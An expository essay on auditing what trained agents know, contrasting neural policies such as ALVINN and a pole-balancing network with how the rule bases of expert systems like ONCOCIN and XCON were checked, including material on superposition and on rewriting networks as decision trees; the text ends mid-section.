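# Checking What a Trained Agent Knows: Neural Policies Compared with Rule-Based Systems

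## What does it mean to check an agent for what it knows?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or the software that steers a car. People who build, buy or regulate agents often want to know what an agent bases its choices on, and whether those are the right things. When programmers write the agent as a list of if-then rules, an expert in the task can read the list and point out what is wrong or missing. Many modern agents instead run on neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples or from trial and error. What a network has learned is stored in thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers, and researchers have argued since at least the early 1990s over how much of it anyone can check.

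### ALVINN and the grass

An early and well-documented case is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a vehicle from a camera image. While a person drove, the network received the camera image and the driver's steering direction, and a training procedure adjusted the network until its steering came close to the driver's. Nobody gave it a description of a road. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that this training takes about five minutes of driving.

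In his thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, Pomerleau (1992) describes training a network on a two-mile stretch of a four-lane divided highway and then letting it drive. It drove for about four miles before coming to a bridge with concrete barriers along its edge, where the vehicle swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over.

The trouble was that the bridge had no grass. Along the training stretch, the grass median always appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image. The further left the vehicle drifted, the bigger the triangle grew, and the further right the human driver had to steer. The triangle's size therefore predicted the correct steering direction very well, and training gave it a great deal of influence over steering.

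Pomerleau supports this diagnosis with two checks. He printed the network's connection strengths as pictures, which showed strong connections from the upper corners of the image and that the network made little use of the centre and bottom. He also tested the network on 32 images in which a guardrail stood where the grass should have been, and the average steering error more than doubled. His repair is further evidence. Adding random speckle to the training images made the steering worse, because speckle hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible. Adding, recolouring or deleting whole patches, mostly near the upper corners, worked much better. The connections from the corners shrank, the network came to rely mainly on the line at the left of the lane, and it crossed the same bridge on a run of 21.2 miles, which ended when the road changed width.

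The story is usually told slightly differently. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, from 2016, sets it on city streets and says Pomerleau found the fault only by testing how the software responded to many visual stimuli. The thesis relies at least as much on the pictures of the connections. The popular version leaves out these pictures, which matter because they are a case of someone learning about a network by looking inside it.

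Looking inside did not always work, even on a network this small. Pomerleau trained another network on a single-lane road without left turns, and wrote that the pictures of its connections gave little hint of anything wrong. The gap became obvious when he varied the position and angle of the road in the input image and recorded the network's response. Wherever the road called for a left turn, the network strongly suppressed the correct steering output.

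### Policies, weights and rules

An agent's *policy* is the function that turns what it observes into an action. It is usually written $\pi(s) = a$, where $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. Some policies instead give a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. ALVINN's policy turns a 30 by 32 grid of pixels into a steering direction.

ALVINN learned by imitation. Many other agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes as a loop: the agent acts, arrives in a new situation, receives a number called a reward, and over many rounds learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with nobody ever showing it a good move. This makes a practical difference to anyone checking the result, since there is no demonstrator to ask for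 reasons. (ALVINN suggests that asking may not be worth much anyway. The person at the wheel was presumably not steering by the grass.)

A *neural network* consists of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number attached, its *weight*. In the highway version of ALVINN, four intermediate units each receive all 960 pixel values. A unit multiplies every pixel value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and squashes the total into the range from −1 to +1. The result is the unit's *activation*:

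$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i} w_{ij}\,x_i + b_j\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from that pixel to unit $j$, $b_j$ is a constant that training also sets, and $\sigma$ is the squashing function. Thirty output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right, then apply the same calculation to the four activations. The vehicle steers in the direction at the middle of the most active group of output units. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, give a total of 3,994 weights. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every image.

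An *if-then rule* pairs a condition with an action. Pomerleau's project also used these rules, for decisions the networks could not make. A person planning a trip drew a line across the road on a digital map, a little before an intersection, and attached a new speed to it. When the vehicle crossed the line, the program slowed it down. Anyone could check whether the vehicle would slow before a particular intersection by looking at the map.

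A *decision tree* arranges such conditions as a series of questions, such as "Is there an obstacle ahead?" and, if so, "Is there more room on the left?" Each answer leads to another question or to an action. Every route from the first question to an action is one if-then rule, so a reader can treat the tree as a rule list. *NEURAL NETS TELL WHY*, a magazine article about expert systems (programs built from such rules) and neural networks, notes that a user can ask an expert system which rules produced its conclusion. A network's weights are numbers rather than symbols, so the same question about a network has no ready answer.

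### What an audit asks

People familiar with a task have views about what a competent agent should use. For highway steering, they would say that lane markings show where the lane is, that the agent should stay clear of concrete barriers, and that roadside grass is a poor guide. These views are the *expected knowledge*, and an *audit* compares them with what an agent contains. Here, saying that an agent "knows" a fact or rule means only that something in the agent functions as that fact or rule, whether or not the agent believes or understands anything.

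An audit can put four questions about an agent, and a learner driver will do to illustrate them.

- *Presence*: is the item there? The learner either knows what a give-way sign means or she doesn't.
- *Use*: does the item drive actions? She can recite the rule about checking the mirror before changing lanes, and changes lanes without looking.
- *Correctness*: is the item right wherever it applies? She leaves two car lengths to the car in front, which is fine in slow town traffic and far too little on a motorway.
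- *Completeness*: is anything missing, or there that should not be? Nobody ever told her what to do when an ambulance comes up behind. She also brakes at green lights, a habit she picked up from her father.

An examiner can test presence by talking to the driver, use by watching her drive, and correctness by watching her drive on several kinds of road. Completeness is harder to test because the examiner works from a list of things somebody thought to check, which is unlikely to include braking at green lights.

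ALVINN had completeness faults in both directions. The network trained without left turns lacked something it needed, and the highway network relied on grass, which nobody would have thought to ask about. The grass was a *shortcut*, a cue that coincides with the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. Good driving did not reveal this reliance, and Pomerleau doubted that more training would have removed it. Grass is a good indicator over many miles of highway, so a network can lower its total error by relying on it, despite large errors on the occasional bridge. A longer training run that included a few bridges might well have left the reliance in place.

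This is the practical case for auditing an agent as well as testing its performance. ALVINN's fault was discovered on an open highway, with a person ready to take the wheel. Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that people can examine a transparent system before deployment to check that its decisions rest on meaningful relations rather than spurious features.

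### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

Researchers can check what an agent knows in two ways, but they have not settled on names for them. Glanois and colleagues use *interpretability* for a property of the model itself: people can follow its workings because of its form. They use *explainability* for something done to a trained model from outside, usually after training and often through a stand-in model. Other writers use the two words interchangeably. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes similarly between *intrinsic* methods, which build an understandable model directly, such as a small decision tree, and *post-hoc* methods, which create an additional model to explain an existing one.

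Researchers have pursued both. Among policy-level methods, Saulières lists 54 works whose policies are understandable by design and 34 that train a readable imitation of an opaque policy. The first figure slightly overstates the amount of work on readability, because it includes twenty works on layered policies, in which a high-level policy chooses among low-level ones, and only twelve of those focus on making the policy readable.

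A readable imitation of this kind is a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is the share of situations, drawn from some stated distribution, in which it chooses the same action as the original. Fidelity can depend heavily on that distribution. Suppose someone had trained a decision tree to imitate the grass-following ALVINN, using only images from the training stretch and allowing the tree to test only for lane markings. Markings and grass moved together on that road, so the tree could have matched the network's steering almost everywhere. A reader would have seen a sensible lane-following policy in the tree, but the network would still have swerved at the bridge. Milani and colleagues warn that an imitation learned from example runs may not hold up in novel situations, and that however well it performs, the explanation is still the approximated model rather than the original policy.

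Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or fits what is known about the domain. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes asking how a model works from asking what else it can tell us, but adds that the distinction is not absolute. Pomerleau's work on ALVINN supports this last point. He analysed the trained network itself, without building a second model to stand in for it, partly by looking at the weights.

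### Simulatable models

Lipton also proposed the strictest standard of readability in common use. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole model and work out, within a reasonable time, what it will do with a given input. He distinguished this from two weaker kinds of transparency, which are understanding the model's individual parts and understanding its training algorithm.

Whether a model is simulatable depends more on its size than its type. Glanois and colleagues note that a very deep decision tree may not be simulatable, while a neural network with a few hidden units may be. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) similarly notes that even if each rule is simple, a person can't reach the decision by thought alone when there are too many rules. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore have to keep them small, as *Interpretable ML Under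 the Microscope* (2026) does by capping their depth.

How small a model must be for people to simulate it is a matter of judgement. Rudin cites the old estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. One earlier group of researchers compared people's estimates of a linear model's output with the true output, while the 2020 paper scored multiple-choice answers about what a formula would produce.

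ALVINN fails the standard of reasonable time. A person following one image through the network with pencil and paper would need to do about 4,000 small calculations. At ten seconds each, that would take eleven hours, for a decision that an earlier version of the system made 25 times a second. The person would then have a steering direction but quite possibly no idea what part the grass played in it. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a forum post, distinguishes stepping through a procedure to the same output from being able to say why the network decides as it does without looking at the exact numbers. An auditor can do both with a short rule list, which is a large part of its appeal.

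### The claim under test

It is common to hear that neural networks are black boxes, and people mean at least two things by it.

The strong form of the black-box claim is that nothing in a neural policy can be checked against expected knowledge. In *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), Lipton questioned the popular version, which is that we can feed in an input and observe the output but cannot reason about what happened in between. The computer scientist Jeff Clune came closer to endorsing the claim when he said of neural networks in Scientific American that "we are no closer to understanding them than we are a human brain". Pomerleau's 1992 thesis took the opposite side, and one of its central claims was that neural networks are not just black boxes.

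In the weaker form of this view, researchers can sometimes show that a network contains and uses a particular item of knowledge, and perhaps that the item is correct over some range of situations, but nobody can list everything a trained network relies on and have good grounds for saying the list is complete.

A single well-supported finding about one network would refute the strong form, taken literally, and the finding about grass looks like a candidate. A defender could reply that ALVINN was tiny and that, according to Scientific American, Pomerleau investigated only after the vehicle had swerved. ALVINN's input was also an image, so a diagram of its weights could look like a road, and for that reason Pomerleau thought weight diagrams were more useful in driving than in other domains. The strength of these replies depends on what researchers can find in larger networks, with less pictorial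 inputs, before anything has gone wrong. Refuting the weaker form would take much more. It would require a method that produces the complete list for a network good enough to be useful, and a reason to believe that the list is complete.

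## How is a rule base checked against what experts know?

In the early 1980s, doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic could consult a program called ONCOCIN about patients on experimental treatment protocols. A protocol sets out when a patient should visit, which drugs she should get, and how to change the doses if, say, her blood counts drop. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that ONCOCIN's name comes from "oncology" and MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program. ONCOCIN based its advice on if-then rules, which programmers wrote from what cancer specialists told them.

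*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a second program that checks such rules and needs no other input. Errors can get into a rule base when the specialist is wrong or forgets a case, when the programmer misunderstands the specialist, or when anyone mistypes. Running the system on test patients catches some of these errors, but a half-built system may not run at all, and Suwa and colleagues thought that even hundreds of test runs could rarely guarantee a rule base free of errors.

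### Turning rules into a table

An ONCOCIN rule sets one value, such as the dose of a drug, when certain conditions hold. Rule 75, for example, covers the drugs in two combinations, MOPP and PAVe. If a patient is starting her first treatment cycle after an aborted cycle, and her blood counts do not require a lower dose, the rule sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous dose.

The checker first groups rules that set the same value for the same drug or drug combination. For each group, it lists every condition the rules mention and builds a table with a row for each combination of those conditions' values. It then works out which rules apply in each row and flags four kinds of problem.

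- *Conflict*: two rules apply in the same situation and set different values.
- *Redundancy*: two rules apply in the same situation and set the same value.
- *Subsumption*: two rules set the same value, but one of them has extra conditions, so the other already covers every case. A rule that tenured professors are faculty adds nothing to a rule that professors are faculty.
- *Missing rule*: no rule applies.

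A default rule, however, does not conflict with an ordinary rule that sets a different value. ONCOCIN tries default rules last and stops as soon as one rule has set the value, so it reaches a default only when every ordinary rule has failed.

### The cytoxan dose

The worked example concerns cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug given in a drug combination called CVP. Someone has just added one rule and deleted another, and wants to check whether the changes caused problems. The seven rules in the group use three conditions: whether the patient's blood counts call for a lower dose, which cycle of chemotherapy this is, and how many cycles have passed since significant radiation treatment. The last two are whole numbers, but the only number that appears in the rules is 1, so the checker treats each of them as either "1" or "other". This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square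 metre of body surface.

| | Counts call for a lower dose? | First chemotherapy cycle? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that set the dose | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | yes | yes | Rule 80: 250 | |
| C2 | yes | yes | yes | Rules 667 and 67: both 250, reduced for the counts | redundant |
| C3 | no | yes | no | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C4 | yes | yes | no | none | missing |
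| C5 | no | no | yes | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | |
| C6 | yes | no | yes | Rule 600: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower. Rule 69: the same, reduced for the counts | conflict |
| C7 | no | no | no | Rule 76 (default): previous dose plus 50 | |
| C8 | yes | no | no | none | missing |

The redundant pair in C2 is harmless for now because ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds and both rules set the same dose. It could cause problems later if someone corrected one rule and overlooked the other.

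The conflict in C6 is more serious. Rules 600 and 69 are both ordinary rules, so the dose would depend on which one the program tried first. Rule 600 looks wrong to a reader because it gives an unreduced dose to a patient whose blood counts call for a reduction. The checker can detect only that the rules conflict, so someone who knows about chemotherapy has to decide which one is wrong.

The default rule does not cover C4 or C8, because it applies only when the counts do not require a lower dose. The two gaps differ only in the cycle number, so deleting one rule could have caused both. For C4, the checker drafts the missing rule in English, filling in all three conditions and leaving the dose blank for the expert.

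### What the checker turned up

*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the researchers' article, describes what they found by running the checker from time to time while building ONCOCIN. The checker suggested missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also detected conflicting and redundant rules, most of which had been assigned the wrong drug or drug combination and so were in the wrong table. The chapter gives no counts, so it doesn't show what share of the errors the checker caught.

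The program also raised a useful false alarm when it proposed a missing rule for a combination of conditions that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several separate yes-or-no conditions would work better as values of a single condition. Programmers and specialists alike found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules, which suggests that even people who could read every rule had some trouble seeing what the rules did together.

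### Before and after ONCOCIN

Randall Davis built an earlier program, TEIRESIAS, in the 1970s for MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections. When an expert found that MYCIN had misdiagnosed a case, TEIRESIAS helped her trace the error to particular rules and change them. It also compared each new rule with the existing rules for the same conclusion. If most of those mentioned a condition that the new rule lacked, TEIRESIAS suggested adding it. This is a kind of check against expected knowledge, though the expectations came from rules people had already written.

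Lockheed developed the CHECK program in the mid-1980s to extend ONCOCIN's approach to other systems. Its 1985 description, *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, adds circular rules, conditions that nothing can satisfy, and conclusions that are never used to the list of problems. CHECK compares rules in pairs, condition with condition and conclusion with conclusion. It finds circular rules by looking for conclusions that serve as conditions of other rules. Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987), in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, report that CHECK had been used to analyse a wide variety of rule bases.

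Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), who surveyed five checkers in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, were less impressed by CHECK. They complain that the papers on CHECK show no examples from real rule bases. They also point out that CHECK looks only for condition values that appear in no rule, a much weaker test than ONCOCIN's search through all combinations of those values.

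Both programs also miss problems that arise only when several rules work in sequence. Suppose one rule concludes that a patient has an infection, a second that patients with infections need a drug, and a third that patients over 80 must not have it. No two of these rules start from the same conditions, yet together they give contradictory advice about an 85-year-old with an infection. A later tool, KB-Reducer, follows every chain of rules back to the facts it starts from, and so can detect contradictions of this kind. The work is slow. Preece and colleagues give its running time on a base of 570 rules as 10 hours. (Another survey, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, gives the same 10 hours but only 370 rules.)

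Some rule languages allow general statements about any object. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, note that no algorithm can find every inconsistency in an arbitrary rule base written in such a language. They also show that consistency depends on the facts as well as the rules. For example, "if p, then q" and "if p, then not q" conflict only when p is true.

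### How large the tables get

The number of rows in a table is the product of the numbers of values that its conditions can take:

$$N = v_1 \times v_2 \times \cdots \times v_k$$

Here $k$ is the number of conditions and $v_i$ is the number of values of condition $i$. For cytoxan this comes to eight. Preece and colleagues describe a base of only 144 rules, with 49 conditions of three values each. A single table for it would need $3^{49}$ rows, or about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take more than seven million years to check them all.

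ONCOCIN avoids this because its rules fall into many small groups. Other rule bases do not divide this way. Preece and colleagues had two, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules set the same value and would have ended up in one table.

The COVER tool needed to check only about 11,000 combinations of conditions for the 144-rule base. It starts with the smallest combinations and combines conditions only if the existing rules connect them. Its developers acknowledge that it may therefore miss a gap if the programmer never connected two conditions that matter together.

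### What a clean table leaves open

ONCOCIN's checker has a version of the same weakness, because the columns of its tables come from the rules. If a drug were dangerous for patients with poor kidney function and no rule mentioned kidneys, the table would have no column for kidney function and could be full even though that knowledge was missing. O'Keefe and O'Leary make the general point that completeness checks can detect some places where knowledge is probably missing but cannot establish that a system's knowledge is complete.

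Rules make it easier to see when an agent relies on something it shouldn't. If someone had written ALVINN as a rule base that steered by the grass, one of its tables would have had a column headed "grass", and a driving instructor could have objected to it before the vehicle reached a bridge.

A table can also be consistent and complete but still wrong. If somebody typed 2,500 instead of 250 in every cytoxan rule, the checker would flag the same four rows as before, because it compares the doses with each other and never with a safe dose.

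One of ONCOCIN's own tables, which reduces the dose of the drug DTIC when a patient's white blood cell count is low, raises a similar question. Patients get 25 percent of the dose at counts from 1.5 thousand up to 2 thousand, and 50 percent in the next band up. Because the default is 100 percent, the table read on its own gives the full dose to patients with counts below 1.5 thousand, who have the fewest white cells. The checker found no problems. Quite possibly other rules stopped treatment altogether at such counts, but neither the checker nor a reader can tell from this table, so a specialist would want to ask whether they did.

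Some of the flagged problems are false alarms. A complete table has rows for combinations that need no rules, such as pregnant men and alcoholic infants. Subsumed rules are sometimes deliberate, as when a programmer writes a specific rule for the usual case and a general one to fall back on. Redundancy is harmless in ONCOCIN, but in a system such as MYCIN, which adds up weights of evidence, a duplicated rule counts the same evidence twice. Suwa and colleagues regard only conflict, among the kinds of inconsistency they define, as certain to be an error. An expert therefore has to review the flags, and Suwa and colleagues wanted the program to record the expert's reasons so that it would not raise the same alarm again.

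One response is to write down more of what the expert knows. *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems*, by Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues, describes EVA, a Lockheed project in which people could declare, for example, that nothing can be new, big and broken at once, or that a student's age must lie in a certain range. A declared maximum dose would catch the 2,500. But somebody has to think of each declaration, and it can be wrong too. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that the declarations themselves need checking and may grow larger than the rule base.

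A 1997 experiment gives a rough idea of how many faults these tools catch. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, took a system of 207 rules for looking after satellite batteries and had different people plant about 25 plausible faults in each of three copies. They then tried a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a tool that generates test cases. Each tool led them to more than 30 percent of the faults, and the three together to more than 70 percent. Wrong numbers were among the hardest faults to find, and neither checker could detect them.

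The experiment measures what tools find, using a correct copy of the system in place of experts, so it does not show how many faults a specialist would have found by reading the rules. There is some evidence that reading alone is not enough. Preece, Talbot and Vignollet summarise an earlier study by Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, in which programmers and specialists searched two nuclear-power systems for planted faults. An enhanced version of COVER helped both groups significantly.

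### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey, who had been trying to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that its rules left out much of what the experts knew.

One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. The rule base contained the prohibition but not the reason. MYCIN could follow the rule without the reason, but a doctor who knows it can also see when to break the rule, for instance if tetracycline is the only drug likely to save the child's life. Someone auditing the rules would find this one present and, in ordinary cases, correct, but she would have to know the reason already to decide whether the rule is right wherever it applies.

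Clancey also found that some conditions in the rules had nothing to do with medicine. A rule about meningitis in alcoholics first required the patient to be over 17. This condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but it looks just like a medical one, so a student might well conclude that the disease behaves differently at 18.

It is also hard to work out what the rules in a very large rule base will do together. Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, one of the best-known commercial expert systems, to determine the components for customers' computer orders. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed every year, and that changing the system was getting harder. Digital was by then rewriting it in a language designed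 to make changes easier.

Part of the difficulty is how such systems run. XCON was written in OPS5, a language in which many rules can apply at once and a built-in procedure picks the one to carry out. A new rule can therefore stop an old, unchanged rule from running. O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a system whose rules pass every check can still behave unexpectedly if its developers do not fully understand this procedure. An engineer could read any rule in XCON, but she generally had to run the program to find out whether that rule would affect a particular order. With a decision tree, however large, she could have followed a single route for each order.

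## Why can a network's weights not be checked in the same way?

An engineer can open a network's file as easily as XCON's rules and see every weight. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight and activation, and they think the obstacle to a theory of these systems is complexity rather than opacity.

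People give four reasons why an expert still can't audit weights as she would audit rules: no part of the network corresponds to a rule, many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, the network amounts to far too many rules, and a computer may take too long to answer questions about it. These are separate arguments, and some are much better than others.

A small network is enough to test most of them. A common exercise in reinforcement learning is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is turning. Suppose its network has one layer of 64 intermediate units and two outputs. Each output scores one of the two pushes, and the agent makes the push with the higher score. Like ALVINN's units, each intermediate unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant.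 Instead of the squashing function, it then applies *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

The whole policy is 450 numbers, which would fit on a page. The intermediate units have 256 weights and 64 constants, and the outputs have 128 weights and two constants.

### No unit stands for a rule

A specialist who doubts ONCOCIN's Rule 75 can find it in one place and read it. A network may instead hold an item of knowledge as a *distributed representation*, spread over many units that each also help to represent other items. Similarly, the binary number 1101 stands for thirteen, but none of its digits does so alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea in neural networks to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

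Some units have a clear meaning. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who inspected the units of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Elhage, Hume and colleagues mention units in a vision network that respond to curves, but add that units this clear seem to be rare in large language models (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022).

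One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it, and a layer's dimensions are usually its units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if there are more features than units, not every feature can have its own unit.

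It may seem odd that the features fit at all. Suppose a driving network has to keep track of an ambulance behind ($a$) and a level crossing ahead ($c$), each on a scale from 0 to 1, and has only one internal number, $h$, for both. It can store the difference:

$$h = a - c, \qquad \hat a = \max(0, h), \qquad \hat c = \max(0, -h)$$

An ambulance at 0.8 with no crossing gives $h = 0.8$, and a crossing at 0.6 with no ambulance gives $h = -0.6$. Later units can read either value back correctly. When both are present, $h$ is 0.2, and the network registers a faint ambulance and no crossing. This rarely matters if the two rarely occur together. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result for two features in one dimension in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. As the features become rarer, this kind of reading recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear reading leaves at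 least half the variation in each unexplained.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept only the two most important. When the features were mostly zero, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. In a similar experiment with 20 features and five numbers, the extra features first appeared as pairs pointing in opposite directions, like the ambulance and the crossing. The researchers thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

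Better evidence from small networks came four years later. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with fewer units than the 100 features it had to process. Trained with an objective that penalised large errors heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. An alternative solution that handled half the features exactly and made a constant correction for the rest had a loss about 26 times higher. This suggests that networks can compute with shared units as well as store things in them, although the paper's title describes this only as likely.

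The evidence for superposition in large networks is still indirect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, cites the toy networks as proof that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Barez and colleagues still list it among the field's hypotheses. Researchers have also used it to explain why networks improve steadily with size and why tiny changes to an input can make them produce wrong outputs, but these explanations don't establish that it occurs.

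Shi and colleagues give two reasons for caution. First, a unit can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activations of two units, and another raises the first unit's activation and lowers the second's. Each unit responds to both features, yet the sum of the activations gives the first feature and the difference gives the second, with no interference. Second, a good score for a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into features, is weak evidence that the network being studied uses those features. When researchers kept the directions in a sparse autoencoder close to their random starting points, it scored close to a fully trained one on several standard tests.

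So the argument rules out labelling units one at a time, at least in language models. Some things in a network can still be found, because someone who knew how $h$ worked could read the ambulance back from it. The main problem is completeness. An auditor could go through all 64 units and stop if every item had its own, but if features outnumber units, she has no obvious way to tell when she has finished. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean W. Ball quotes Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, who worries that most features may be so rare that they amount to unobservable "dark matter". Ball concludes that networks may never be perfectly explainable, which is close to the weaker form of the black-box claim.

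### The same behaviour in other weights

Swapping any two of the pole balancer's intermediate units, along with all their connections, leaves the policy unchanged, because each output adds up the same products in a different order. The 64 units can be arranged in $64!$ orders, or about $1.3 \times 10^{89}$, all of which give the same policy. Because the units use ReLU, the outputs also stay the same if every weight going into a unit and the unit's constant are doubled and every weight coming out is halved. Any other positive factor works too, so there are infinitely many ways to write down this one policy.

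There is therefore no correct set of weights for an expert to compare with the trained ones. Two engineers could train identical pole balancers and end up with weights that look nothing alike.

This argument is weak on its own, though. Sixty-four rules can also be listed in $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ orders, and that doesn't make them unreadable. Order can even matter more for rules, as it did for ONCOCIN's conflicting cytoxan doses. An auditor could adopt a convention, such as rescaling each unit's incoming weights to a standard length and sorting the units by their first weight. She could also ask questions whose answers don't depend on the order, such as which situations switch a given unit on.

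The argument is stronger in parts of a network where no function like ReLU acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. Applying any reversible linear transformation $M$ to the embeddings and its inverse $M^{-1}$ in the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged, although every number in every list may have changed. The twelfth number in such a list therefore has no meaning on its own. Particular combinations of the numbers can still mean something, and an auditor would have to look for those.

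### How many rules is a network worth?

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, shows that a network can be rewritten exactly as a decision tree, with no approximation. For a ReLU network the idea is simple. At any moment each unit is either on, passing its total along unchanged, or off, contributing nothing. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network is a single linear formula. The tree asks of each unit in turn whether its total is positive, and each leaf holds the formula for one pattern. (Smooth functions such as ALVINN's have no such switching points, and for them the equivalent tree is infinitely wide.)

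Aytekin's smallest example is a network with four intermediate units in two layers, trained to output the square of a number between −2.5 and 2.5. Its units use a slight variant of ReLU. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 leaves, but many of them are impossible. Once the tree has established that $x$ is below −1.16, for example, it need not ask whether $x$ is below 0.32. After he removed the impossible leaves, five were left:

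| Input | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

Aytekin concludes from this tree that the network has not learned the symmetry of squaring, since the boundaries lie differently on the two sides of zero, and that its answers get worse as the input moves further out. A reader can also see that the network outputs about −0.23 for an input of 0.11, which is wrong because no square is negative. Reading the tree's five rows is a full audit of the network, though squaring a number is a simple task that doesn't require a neural network.

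Aytekin warns that in a larger network, a first layer of 64 units alone gives the tree at least $2^{64}$ branches, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. That figure is far too high for the pole balancer, because with only four inputs, most combinations of on and off units can never occur.

To count the patterns that can, consider the situations in which one unit's total is exactly zero. With two inputs they form a straight line across a sheet of paper, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. With four inputs they form a flat three-dimensional boundary through a four-dimensional space. Let $R(n,d)$ be the largest number of regions that $n$ such boundaries can make in $d$ dimensions, and add the boundaries one at a time. The last boundary is itself a space of $d-1$ dimensions, which the other $n-1$ boundaries cut into at most $R(n-1,d-1)$ pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in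 two. So

$$R(n,d) = R(n-1,d) + R(n-1,d-1), \qquad R(0,d) = R(n,0) = 1$$

On paper this gives 1, 2, 4 and 7 regions for zero, one, two and three lines, which is easy to check with a pencil. Sums of binomial coefficients obey the same rule, so the solution for 64 units and four inputs is

$$R(64,4) = \sum_{i=0}^{4} \binom{64}{i} = 1 + 64 + 2{,}016 + 41{,}664 + 635{,}376 = 679{,}121$$

A trained network may have fewer regions, and some will cover positions or angles that the cart and pole never reach. Still, a page of 450 numbers can define 679,121 rules, each with its own formula. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about eleven weeks without a break. A second layer of 64 units could divide each region into as many as 679,121 smaller ones, raising the limit to about 460 billion.

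A network is in effect a very compact way to write a large decision tree. *Locally Constant Networks*, by Jaakkola and Lee, shows that $M$ units in a related kind of network can represent a tree with $2^M$ leaves.

An obvious objection is that a huge rule base such as XCON's is also unreadable, so the difficulty depends on an agent's size rather than on whether it uses rules or a network. The argument also applies only to human readers, since a computer could search the pole balancer's regions fairly quickly for the ones an auditor cared about.

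### What questions cost

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is for a computer to answer such an auditor's questions. It compares three classes of model whose inputs and output are all yes or no. The first contains decision trees and a slightly broader family of diagrams in which branches can rejoin. The second contains *perceptrons*, which are networks with no intermediate units, and the third contains multilayer ReLU networks.

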